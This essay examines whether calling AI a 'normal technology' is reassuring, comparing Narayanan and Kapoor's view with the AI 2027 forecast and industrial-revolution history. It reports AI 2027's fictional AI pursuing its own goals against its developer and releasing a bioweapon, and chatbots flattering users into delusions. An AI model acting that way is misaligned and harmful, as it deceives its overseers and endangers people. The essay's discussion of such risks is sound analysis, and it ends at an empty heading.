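# Does the Industrial Revolution Count as a Normal Technology? What Calling AI "Normal" Does and Does Not Imply

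## What does it mean to call AI a normal technology?

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a view they called "AI as normal technology" in a long essay of the same name. They see AI as a powerful tool that people and organisations control, and they expect its effects to depend on how society takes it up, as the effects of electricity and the internet did. Five months later, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done.

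The debate that followed has often conflated three questions: how large a change AI will bring, how fast the change will come, and whether people will stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is roughly that the change may be very large, that it will take decades, and that people will stay in control.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's usage, "even transformative, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet are 'normal'", so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They contrast this with a view they find in both utopian and dystopian writing, that AI resembles a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Utopians hope such an entity will cure diseases and end scarcity, and dystopians fear it will take over. In both accounts, AI itself determines what happens next.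 Narayanan and Kapoor reject that idea, and they also reject technological determinism in general, the view that a technology's own logic fixes its social effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that economic and social transformation will take decades, and that people will keep control even of AI far more advanced than today's. They call this prediction their median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and exclude military AI. Their prescription is that people can and should stay in control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They favor a policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and respond to harms that nobody can predict.

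A reader can accept one part and reject another. For example, someone might agree that a chatbot of 2025 was a tool but expect something very different by 2030. The prescription depends heavily on the prediction. Some measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as the open release of AI models, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so they advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

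Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control rests on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. For the feared disaster to happen, capable systems would also have to acquire power, and people would have to lose control of them. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from acquiring power, and they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make sure that even a very powerful AI acts in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from acquiring that power, using methods from ordinary engineering: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and permissions that give a program only the access its task requires.

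They also think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that intelligence has no single scale on which to rank species or machines, and that the fair comparison for an AI system is a person using AI. The history of electricity offers little evidence on these questions, because dynamos did not act on their own initiative and nobody had to limit what they might do. It is much more relevant to their argument about speed.

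### From invention to diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models that power chatbots. Innovation turns these methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use one of them. Diffusion is the spread of their use through society, which may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws when the technology is disruptive.

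For example, researchers invent a language model that can summarise speech. A software company uses it to build an app that listens to medical consultations and drafts patient records, and one doctor in a family practice starts using the app. The remaining work is slower, and a better language model would not do it. The practice has to decide who checks the drafts, patients have to get used to a microphone in the room, and an insurer has to work out who is liable when a drug allergy is missing from the record. In time the practice may change how long its appointments last and whom it hires.

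Narayanan and Kapoor see speed limits at every stage of AI's development and adoption. One of their examples is a tool from Epic, a US maker of medical-records software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Its inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions relied partly on a diagnosis a physician had already made. Because errors like this are hard to catch before deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and regulators to stay cautious.

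"AI as Normal Technology" also warns against measuring adoption by the number of users. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in August 2024. It had spread faster than the personal computer did in its early years. But most of those people used it infrequently, and it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, disputes both points in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, so hospitals that deliberate for years over a sepsis tool are the wrong place to measure it. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical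 decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

This criticism is fair. A doctor can paste a treatment plan into a chatbot this afternoon without involving a committee. But this is evidence about adoption, and the doctor may work better while the practice's staffing, appointments and liability rules stay the same. Electricity took decades to move beyond that stage, and the two groups disagree about whether AI will too.

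### General-purpose technologies

The phrase "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave it its standard meaning in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"* (1995), which they had first circulated in 1992. Such a technology has three properties:

- It spreads to most sectors of the economy.
- It keeps getting better, and so, as the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau put it in their restatement of the criteria, keeps lowering costs for those who use it.
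- It makes further inventions easier in the industries that take it up.

The third property creates a feedback loop. A better steam engine gives mill owners a reason to redesign their mills, and redesigned mills give engine makers a bigger market for better engines. The loop can also stall, because each side's investment pays off only if the other side invests too. Economists therefore expect such technologies to have very large effects that may arrive late.

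The criteria concern a technology's breadth. They don't specify how fast it spreads, who gains or loses from it, or whether anyone can steer it. Placing AI in the same class as electricity is therefore a claim about how large its effects could be, and implies nothing about safety or fairness. Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim about human control separately.

Steam power is a standard example of the class and was part of the industrial revolution, the shift to mechanised, fossil-fuelled production that began in Britain around 1760 and whose first phase ran to about 1850. Spinning machines such as James Hargreaves's jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame moved cotton-making from cottages into mills. James Watt's improved steam engine, which he patented in 1769, burned much less coal than earlier engines and eventually drove many kinds of machinery. Ironmasters smelted with coke instead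 of charcoal, and from the 1820s engineers combined iron, coal and steam in the railway. The industrial revolution was the change a society went through as several technologies, including the steam engine, spread through it together, rather than a technology itself.

### The rival forecast: *AI 2027*

In the same month as the essay on normal technology, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project. The story opens with the prediction that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the industrial revolution.

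The engine of the story is AI that does AI research. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its models to design better models, which then do the same job faster. The name for this loop is recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* puts numbers on it in the form of a multiplier on progress in algorithms, the methods by which developers turn computing power into performance. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so that a week of research yields what would otherwise have taken a week and a half. It reaches three in January 2027, ten in June and fifty in September. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the authors' reckoning. The other half comes from additional computing power, which grows at its usual pace, so a multiplier of ten speeds up progress as a whole about fivefold. On that basis the milestones follow quickly:

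| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research, but faster and at low cost | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly outperform the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far surpass the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

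By September 2027 OpenBrain's leading model has goals of its own and is working against the company. The scenario then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, the race continues and the AI releases a bioweapon that kills most of humanity, as the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman recounts in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025).

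The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI of this kind, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. Such a detailed story is bound to be wrong in places, so its direction and pace are a better test than its individual details.

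In August, the team judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They revised that view sharply in November, after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

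AI is already speeding up AI research, but superintelligence remains a forecast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported that they had set leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers had firmly rejected the resulting papers. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. But their main argument does not depend on the results of those tests, because they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI changes society, whatever happens in the laboratories. The AI Futures Project answers that laboratories, governments and armed forces will adopt AI quickly, and that a superintelligent system could help its owners remove the remaining obstacles.

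### A reassuring word for large upheavals

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, they don't rule out change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Electricity is normal by their definition, steam power passes the same economic tests, and they compare the present with the start of the first industrial revolution. A casual reader could still take "normal" as a denial of such change, because they use the word in reply to Kokotajlo and colleagues, who predict something bigger than the industrial revolution.

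Sympathetic readers also have trouble with the word "normal". In his Prospect column, Zuckerman largely agrees with the argument and writes that electricity and the internet did not require "a thoroughgoing overhaul of our laws, economies and politics". That description does not fit industrial Britain, where Parliament redrew the franchise in 1832, created factory inspectors in 1833 and rebuilt poor relief in 1834. Zuckerman's own worry is that "normal" implies AI behaves in the understandable ways of earlier machines. He points to a day in May 2025 when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejects the label in the title of her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), and treats the choice of word as a matter of rhetoric at the very least.

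Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained that by "normal" they meant neither "mundane" nor "predictable". But people ordinarily use the word to reassure each other, and here it covers some of the largest economic upheavals on record. It is far from obvious how much reassurance anyone about to live through another should take from it.

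## What is the objection from the industrial revolution, and who makes it?

Critics who raise this objection accept Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but deny that it gives anyone a reason to feel reassured. In steps, the argument is:

1. Normal technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term, include those behind the industrial revolution.
2. The industrial revolution and similar upheavals brought violent and destabilising change.
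3. So the fact that AI is a normal technology is no evidence that AI will not bring violent and destabilising change.

A person can accept the conclusion without predicting that AI will start wars or ruin a generation of workers, because the conclusion only removes one reason for expecting that AI won't. To predict harm, a critic would also have to show that technologies of this kind usually cause upheaval, and one example from Britain isn't enough to show that.

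Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly deny that the technologies behind the industrial revolution are normal under the definition in *AI as Normal Technology*. They could reply that the upheaval came from many technologies together rather than from any single one, but that offers little reassurance unless AI arrives without other new technologies.

They have more room to dispute the claim that the industrial revolution brought violent and destabilising change. Because they reject technological determinism, they can say that mill owners and parents, not steam engines, sent children into the mills, and that Parliament allowed it for decades. On this view the damage depended on institutions, and a country that already has factory inspectors, trade unions and unemployment insurance might get through a similar change with much less suffering. Similarly, oil has paid for corruption and civil war in some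 countries, while Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, has done well out of it (though oil also made up a smaller share of Norway's economy). This is a respectable answer, but it is reassuring only because of the institutions, so calling a technology "normal" should not reassure a country that lacks them.

The AI Futures Project can accept both premises, since its members dispute something else, namely that AI will stay a normal technology at all.

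The weakest point in the argument is the phrase "no evidence". Suppose someone puts the chance of violent upheaval at 80% if AI escapes human control and at 40% if it is a normal technology, and thinks the two cases equally likely. If she then becomes convinced that AI is normal, her overall estimate falls from 60% to 40%, which still gives her good reason to worry. A careful critic should therefore say that being normal may make violent upheaval less likely without making it unlikely.

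### The word, the record and the claim that AI is unique

Some people who dislike the phrase "normal technology" object only to the word "normal". To most people it suggests smartphones and autocorrect. Some readers of Narayanan's interviews understand him to expect AI that could eventually take over most of a chief executive's big decisions, and they can't see what is normal about that. A defender can answer that executives might rely on many narrow tools rather than on one artificial mind. That answer defends the forecast, but the word would still mislead anyone who hadn't heard that answer. A better name would settle this complaint.

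Familiarity with older technologies is another reason to distrust the word "normal". A reader commenting at Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, coined the term "Ad Normalis fallacy" for dismissing worries about a new invention because people once worried about an older one and it turned out fine. The reader argued that people accept the older invention because they were born after it arrived or were young enough to find it exciting, and that humanity never collectively decided it was a good idea. This is only a reader's comment, but it fits the industrial revolution well. Everyone now living in Britain was born after the handloom weavers lost their trade, so they can easily feel relaxed about a transition they didn't go through.

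The argument in the numbered steps is about history, so renaming AI would not answer it. Mill towns were crowded whether Narayanan and Kapoor call steam power a normal technology or an abnormal one.

Other critics hold that AI is unlike any earlier technology. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it shifts the question to what it means to be human, which it argues AI might change more than any other technology in history. *The future will be weirder than that* makes a similar argument to animal-welfare campaigners who put AI in the same category as the steam engine or the internet. It considers only two futures plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world so strange that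 factory farming has no place in it.

These critics may well be right, but they can't use the industrial revolution as evidence for their view. The objection in the numbered steps works only if the past is some guide to AI. If AI is unlike anything that came before it, nobody can learn much about it from the history of child labour in Lancashire. A critic can reasonably argue both that AI would be alarming even if it were normal and that it isn't normal, but accepting one claim gives a reader no extra reason to accept the other.

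### What Scott Alexander has argued

Scott Alexander's July 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, written for the AI Futures Project, does not contain the argument in the numbered steps. Most of the reply concerns how quickly AI will advance and spread, whether people can control it, and why an analysis that leaves out the armed forces is incomplete. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known critics of their view, so it would be easy to credit the objection to him.

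The industrial revolution comes up near the end, as a measure of time. Narayanan and Kapoor had declined to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today but still a tool. They argued by analogy that people at the dawn of the first industrial revolution could usefully have tried to imagine an industrial world and prepare for it, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project could not get dates from Narayanan and Kapoor, so they made a guess from the analogy. Industrialisation and electrification were about 50 to 100 years apart, depending on where one puts the start and peak of each, and perhaps Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar gap in mind between normal AI and whatever comes after it. Alexander and his colleagues stressed that this was their own guess, and that the real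 figure might be 25 years or 200.

They expect transformative AI much sooner, probably in less than 25 years. For the sake of argument, though, they accepted the longer gap and asked what people should do about a crisis that far away. Their answer was to start preparing. They gave four examples of problems that people now wish their predecessors had tackled decades ago:

- climate change, which an early commitment to nuclear power could have eased;
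- the American federal debt, then $36 trillion;
- bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics;
- the shortage of affordable housing in big cities.

They conceded that distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, which makes early action less valuable, but said it still has some value, especially when the danger would come within their own lifetimes or their children's.

This argument resembles the objection from the industrial revolution in that the critic grants Narayanan and Kapoor a premise but denies that it is reassuring. But Alexander and his colleagues granted slow progress and worried about where it would eventually lead. They did not argue that a slow, normal transition would itself be violent, and they did not draw on what happened to workers or to peace between 1760 and 1850, so someone could accept that whole part of their reply and still believe that the industrial revolution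 went smoothly.

Alexander returned to the subject a year later. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he names the normal-technology team once, when he explains why he leaves some chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2045. He calls this an "Outside View argument", meaning that some smart people think a late date is possible and he might be wrong. His own estimates show that he disagrees with the team about speed. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He sees an even chance that, within ten years of its arrival, AGI will be doing at least half of that work. He also sees an even chance that, within four years of its arrival, AI will clearly outdo the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. On his estimates, superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, there won't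 be time for a long transition of the industrial kind, and whether such transitions are painful matters much less.

### Is the historical record reassuring?

David Manheim makes the objection most directly in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the risks of AI. He accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to previous technological revolutions, but disagrees with what they predict from it because he has a darker view of those revolutions.

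Manheim argues against the common belief that technology improves the world even though it creates some losers. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts by assuming that long-term progress in science, technology and values has tended to make people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous. Manheim agrees about the long term, but objects that this way of thinking leaves out the transitions, which can do immense harm for generations.

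His two main cases are farming and industry. Farming produced more food and larger populations, but by his account most people had much worse health and shorter lives for around ten thousand years, while the rich and powerful did very well. Industry gave consumers cheaper goods but exposed workers and their families to accidents, pollution and disease, and he notes that death rates rose in the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children. He also writes that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840, which is much too high. Well under half of the population had a recorded occupation of any kind, and many people who made things for a living still worked at home or in small workshops. The case against the industrial towns doesn't depend on that figure, but the error is a reason not to treat the post as a work of history.

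Manheim recognised that these two cases had given him the idea, so they were a poor test of it. To find others, he asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations in human history. It listed farming, writing, metalworking (iron above all), the fossil-fuelled industrial revolution, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term impact, ChatGPT gave a positive answer that included more people per area of land, memory outside the human brain, and cheap, strong tools. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative for most of the people it immediately affected. ChatGPT gave a case for each of the five. Its case against early writing, for example, was that writing mostly helped palaces, temples and tax collectors, and made ordinary people easier to count and put to work.

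Manheim calls this "an admittedly leading question", and adds that ChatGPT knew his earlier work, which biased the answer further. He deserves credit for publishing both versions, but the list is very weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible case for almost anything on request. One reader of the post thought the argument worked well for farming, fairly well for writing, and much less well after that. The reader pointed out that deaths had exceeded births in large cities since Roman times and that child labour was normal long before the steam engine, so it is unclear how much of the misery was new. The reader also said that electricity and telephones helped most people as soon as they were connected. Manheim granted that electrification was arguable, though he thought it a far smaller revolution without the information technology that came with it. He maintained that pollution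 clearly did huge harm in the first industrial areas.

Manheim also looked for technologies that did good from the start, and found several. Vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control have a strong claim to have helped people immediately and ever since. Refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles arguably did too. ChatGPT also suggested the printing press, but Manheim rejected it because religious division, propaganda and war came before most of the benefits of mass literacy.

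Manheim's explanation for these exceptions is more useful than the count of cases. A vaccine directly benefits the person who receives it. A technology that changes how people produce things or coordinate tends to strengthen whoever is already powerful, and other people can end up worse off even while output grows. AI belongs mostly in this second group, although it may also help to design vaccines. If Manheim is right about the mechanism, the question to ask about any new technology is who will be able to use it first and whether it gives them power over everyone else.

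For the same reason, AI's benefits so far don't impress him. Early farming brought more food, and early industry brought jobs and cheap goods. The harm came later, through indirect effects such as crowding and the concentration of power. So he would expect AI to start well too. He may be right, but his view is hard to test, because good news about AI today fits it about as well as bad news does.

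The American journalist Derek Thompson uses a similar list of troubles to explain the appeal of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) writes that it is normal for a new technology to create bubbles and monopolies, as the railways and Standard Oil did, and to destroy some jobs and create others. It is also normal, he writes, to have a period of "safety chaos" before regulators catch up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining, and for attackers and defenders to race each other until they reach a new balance. He adds that the normal view seemed to fit much of the evidence in May 2026, when American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

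Thompson and Manheim hardly differ about what happened. Every item on Thompson's list is a harm from which society recovered, but Manheim focuses on the people who died before the recovery. Thompson describes the effect on jobs as "short-run pain and long-run growth", but a coal miner who died underground before there were safety laws never benefited from that growth. This record is good news about normal technologies to people who care most about the long run, but much less comforting to anyone who expects the short run to last their whole working life.

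Manheim puts one number on his expectations. He offers odds of 2:1, or about 67%, that people will widely agree there was a period when AI was clearly net negative. The odds apply only if transhumanists, who hope that technology will transform the human condition, agree that the world got at least a moderately good future with superintelligence in 2040. This excludes every future that goes badly and every future without superintelligence, which is the kind Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The odds therefore apply to a world in which AI is no longer a normal technology, and they don't measure the chance that a normal technology does harm.

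Manheim also speculates about how long the harm might last. Farming's bad period lasted about 10,000 years and industry's about 100, so he suggests AI's might be far shorter and very intense, though two cases are not enough to show a trend. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, because the bad period might last weeks rather than years, or a friendly superintelligence might bring in a basic income before it eliminates anyone's job. He apologises if these possibilities sound like science fiction, and says he expects that they are.

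### Which past cases should count?

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often similar past cases turned out a certain way. An insurer can do this for car accidents because there have been millions of them and they are much alike. The similar cases are called a reference class, and people can't agree on what belongs in the one for AI. Manheim raises this difficulty against his own argument. Even if technological revolutions are the right class, there have been only a handful and they differed in many ways, so a forecaster's views about what is different this time could easily outweigh the base rate. They may also be the wrong class, since AI may have more in common with the emergence of a new and smarter species.

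Such arguments tend to become what Alexander calls "reference class tennis", in which each side can always answer with another comparison. He uses the term in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), his account of a debate between two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, and compared it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess engines, computers and ships. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, and compared it to nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the evolution of humans from apes. In Alexander's parody, one side says AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other says it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. Yudkowsky had concluded years earlier that the possible analogies contradict each other too much to settle anything, and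 that people should try to reason about how AI itself will work.

In that debate, the industrial revolution was reassuring because it took decades. If AI takes decades too, governments will see it coming and have time to prepare. Manheim sees the same event as a reason for alarm. The two views are compatible, because Christiano was using the industrial revolution to judge how fast AI will change the world, while Manheim is using it to judge what the change will do to people. It could be a good guide to one and a poor guide to the other. Both could also be right, in which case AI will bring a slow change that hurts a great many people.

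Narayanan and Kapoor also have a problem with reference classes. They argue that there is no useful one for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability. The AI Futures Project accuses them of applying this standard selectively. For example, they treat the erosion of social trust as a serious risk of AI, though nobody has a precise model of that either. One could add that the idea of normal technology itself rests on a reference class, which includes electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable defence, which is that they use history mainly to understand how technologies spread, and there are many more examples of that than of catastrophe. But if they rely on this defence, they can't also use history to show that AI's effects will be mild.

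The AI Futures Project illustrates its warning about base rates with an example from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the virus. "Growthers" looked at how quickly cases were multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly, and expected the worst scenarios not to happen, even if they could not say exactly why. The growthers were right. Someone could answer with a scare that came to nothing, and the project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. Choosing between Covid and the comet again requires deciding which precedent applies. The project replies that people should combine expert judgement, a comparison of risks and benefits, and common sense, and should not treat their own uncertainty as proof that they are safe.

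Most of these difficulties don't affect the argument in the numbered steps, because it doesn't rely on a base rate. The conclusion that AI will be gentle because it is normal assumes that normal technologies in general are gentle, and a single violent transition caused by one of them is enough to undermine that assumption. Manheim's larger claim, that such transitions usually hurt most of the people who live through them, needs much stronger historical evidence than a list from ChatGPT.

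## How have the authors clarified "normal", and what does the word still rule out?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the misery of the industrial revolution in their April 2025 essay, a year before Manheim posted his objection. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with industrialisation in three places, for different purposes. In one, they concede much of what Manheim later argued.

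### Foresight, work and exploitation

The best-known comparison, from which Alexander and his colleagues tried to guess dates, is that nobody at the dawn of industry could have predicted electricity or computers. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to look beyond the world they describe, because they reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from ordinary AI to superintelligence. This is modest and probably right, but it means that their forecast ends at some point. They can't promise that what follows will be safe, just as someone in 1770 who could not foresee the electric motor could not have promised that the age of electricity would be safe.

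Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change work in much the way industrialisation did. Most jobs before industrialisation were manual. Machines then took over one manual task after another, and people in factories now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Similarly, a growing share of jobs would consist of supervising AI systems and specifying exactly what they should do. Such specification is surprisingly hard, as companies find when they hire an outside firm to write software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this shift, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth a company's money.

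This is decent evidence that people find new work when machines take over the old. But it compares the workforce before industrialisation with that of a modern factory, and skips the roughly two centuries between them. The objection from the industrial revolution is about people who lived in those centuries, such as a handloom weaver in 1820, who gained nothing from the robot-programming jobs his distant descendants might have.

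Narayanan and Kapoor do mention such people when they discuss "systemic risks", by which they mean large harms spread through society that no single AI system causes. They write that the industrial revolution brought rapid urbanisation with "harsh working conditions, exploitation, and inequality", and that socialism and Marxism grew up in response. They offer this as a precedent for AI. Their list of possible harms includes mass job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. They think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but call them "extremely serious". If AI is normal, they rank these harms above the catastrophes that worry the AI Futures Project.

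Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in their original essay that the industrial revolution brought destabilising change, which is the second step of the objection. Readers who found the word "normal" soothing missed this, and the choice of word is partly to blame.

### A guide for confused readers

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that normal technologies often have effects nobody predicts, because those effects come from complicated interactions between the technology and its users. Their past examples are cars and social media. With AI, the popularity of chatbot companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a name for delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage. Many people had instead expected AI to be manipulating elections by then, which had not happened.

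Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from the other side of the debate. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society were mostly wrong, as he conceded. If even a forecaster who predicts the technology this well can be mostly wrong about society, governments can't plan on the basis of forecasts and will have to react quickly to things they did not expect.

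This clarification makes the word less reassuring, because a technology can be "normal" without its effects being familiar or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the social effects of AI over the next three to five years to be "anyone's guess", even if the technology stopped improving.

They also said that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". They kept "normal" to signal their opposition to the view that AI is an exception to everything history teaches about technology. They deliberately left out "a" before "normal" in the title, "AI as normal technology". They meant only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and were not dividing technologies into normal and abnormal ones and classing AI as normal.

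Their restated thesis is about cause and effect:

1. Many steps separate an increase in what AI can do from any effect on society.
2. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, rather than when developers build it.
3. People, companies and governments can therefore intervene at many points along the way.
4. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

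Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers already think of AI as a normal technology, so the thesis seems "almost tautological" to them. The two authors call it "a very weak claim", worth stating only because believers in superintelligence reject it.

That description suits the first three steps much better than the fourth. Hardly anyone denies that a model has to be used before it can cure diseases. But the dispute is almost entirely about whether a self-improving AI could get past regulators, hospital committees and equipment shortages, and a tautology can't settle that. The weak claim also doesn't imply that change will take decades. Someone could accept that a long chain leads from the laboratory to the economy and still expect AI to get through it in five years, because it does much of the work at each stage. The forecast of slow change and lasting human control needs separate arguments,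 which Narayanan and Kapoor make, but these aren't weak claims. For example, they write in the same guide that keeping AI under control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned readers against accepting their view for the wrong reason. Interest in their essay rose after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. The two found this strange, since they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. This is consistent, but if neither a bad model nor a brilliant one counts as evidence, the view can be tested only against what happens outside the laboratory, which will take decades on their own timetable.

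### Does Alexander's reply talk past them?

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Scott Alexander's July 2025 reply point by point because it "mostly talks past us". They do hold the views on speed, control and superintelligence that he and the AI Futures Project attack, but they say Alexander interprets their work through assumptions they reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is forecasting. They had predicted that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where accurate forecasting of such events was not selected for, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor meant people equipped with training, polls, statistics and software, including AI software,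 not people relying on their evolved abilities alone. They think there is much less to compute in forecasting than in chess, where computation gives machines an overwhelming advantage, so a well-equipped team can extract nearly all the information there is. They may be wrong about that, but Alexander's argument about evolution doesn't show that they are.

The complaint is weaker for recursive self-improvement, which Alexander treats as a crux, meaning a point the disagreement depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't one for them, because better technical design can't overcome obstacles in the outside world. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. An event that would make someone noticeably less confident in a thesis is at least part of a crux, so Alexander had good reason to ask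 about it.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that combining their view with that of *AI 2027* may produce a contradiction, because they think the two rest on such different ideas of cause and effect. If they are wrong, they say, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. They make an exception for readers who accept their economics but doubt their views on safety, because their economic and safety arguments barely overlap.

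### An agreement with the authors of *AI 2027*

In July 2025, some members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, and with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

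They agreed that AI is a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI, which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Before then, people whose task is automated can usually move to another, and industries hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks. They all agreed that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, AI will not be normal.

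Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that they were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. The joint essay, which they signed, does sort them that way, and even uses the phrase "a normal technology", with the article. The two statements can be reconciled, because Narayanan and Kapoor explain that if AI turned out not to be normal, their way of thinking would have failed or stopped being useful. But the joint essay is clearer and makes their view much easier to test, because it describes something that could happen by about 2035 and would show that they were wrong, whereas a weak claim about causes rules out almost nothing.

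The one exception they allow is that their approach might still be helpful if strong AGI arrived gradually, through long experience in the real world. They think a system can't become that capable in a laboratory alone, and that the need for such experience limits the pace. But they regard strong AGI as too distant to plan for.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that this boundary is all that remains of the debate. Whether someone expects any jobs to be left follows almost by definition from whether they believe AI will do everything a person can do, only better. theahura sees no reason why AI should fall short of that, since developers can pay people to be recorded doing any task and then train a model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that recordings rarely capture everything an organisation knows, and that rare but serious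 errors take years of practice to remove. Their example is self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of improvement because each step onto real roads had to be safe.

### The joint forecasts, a year later

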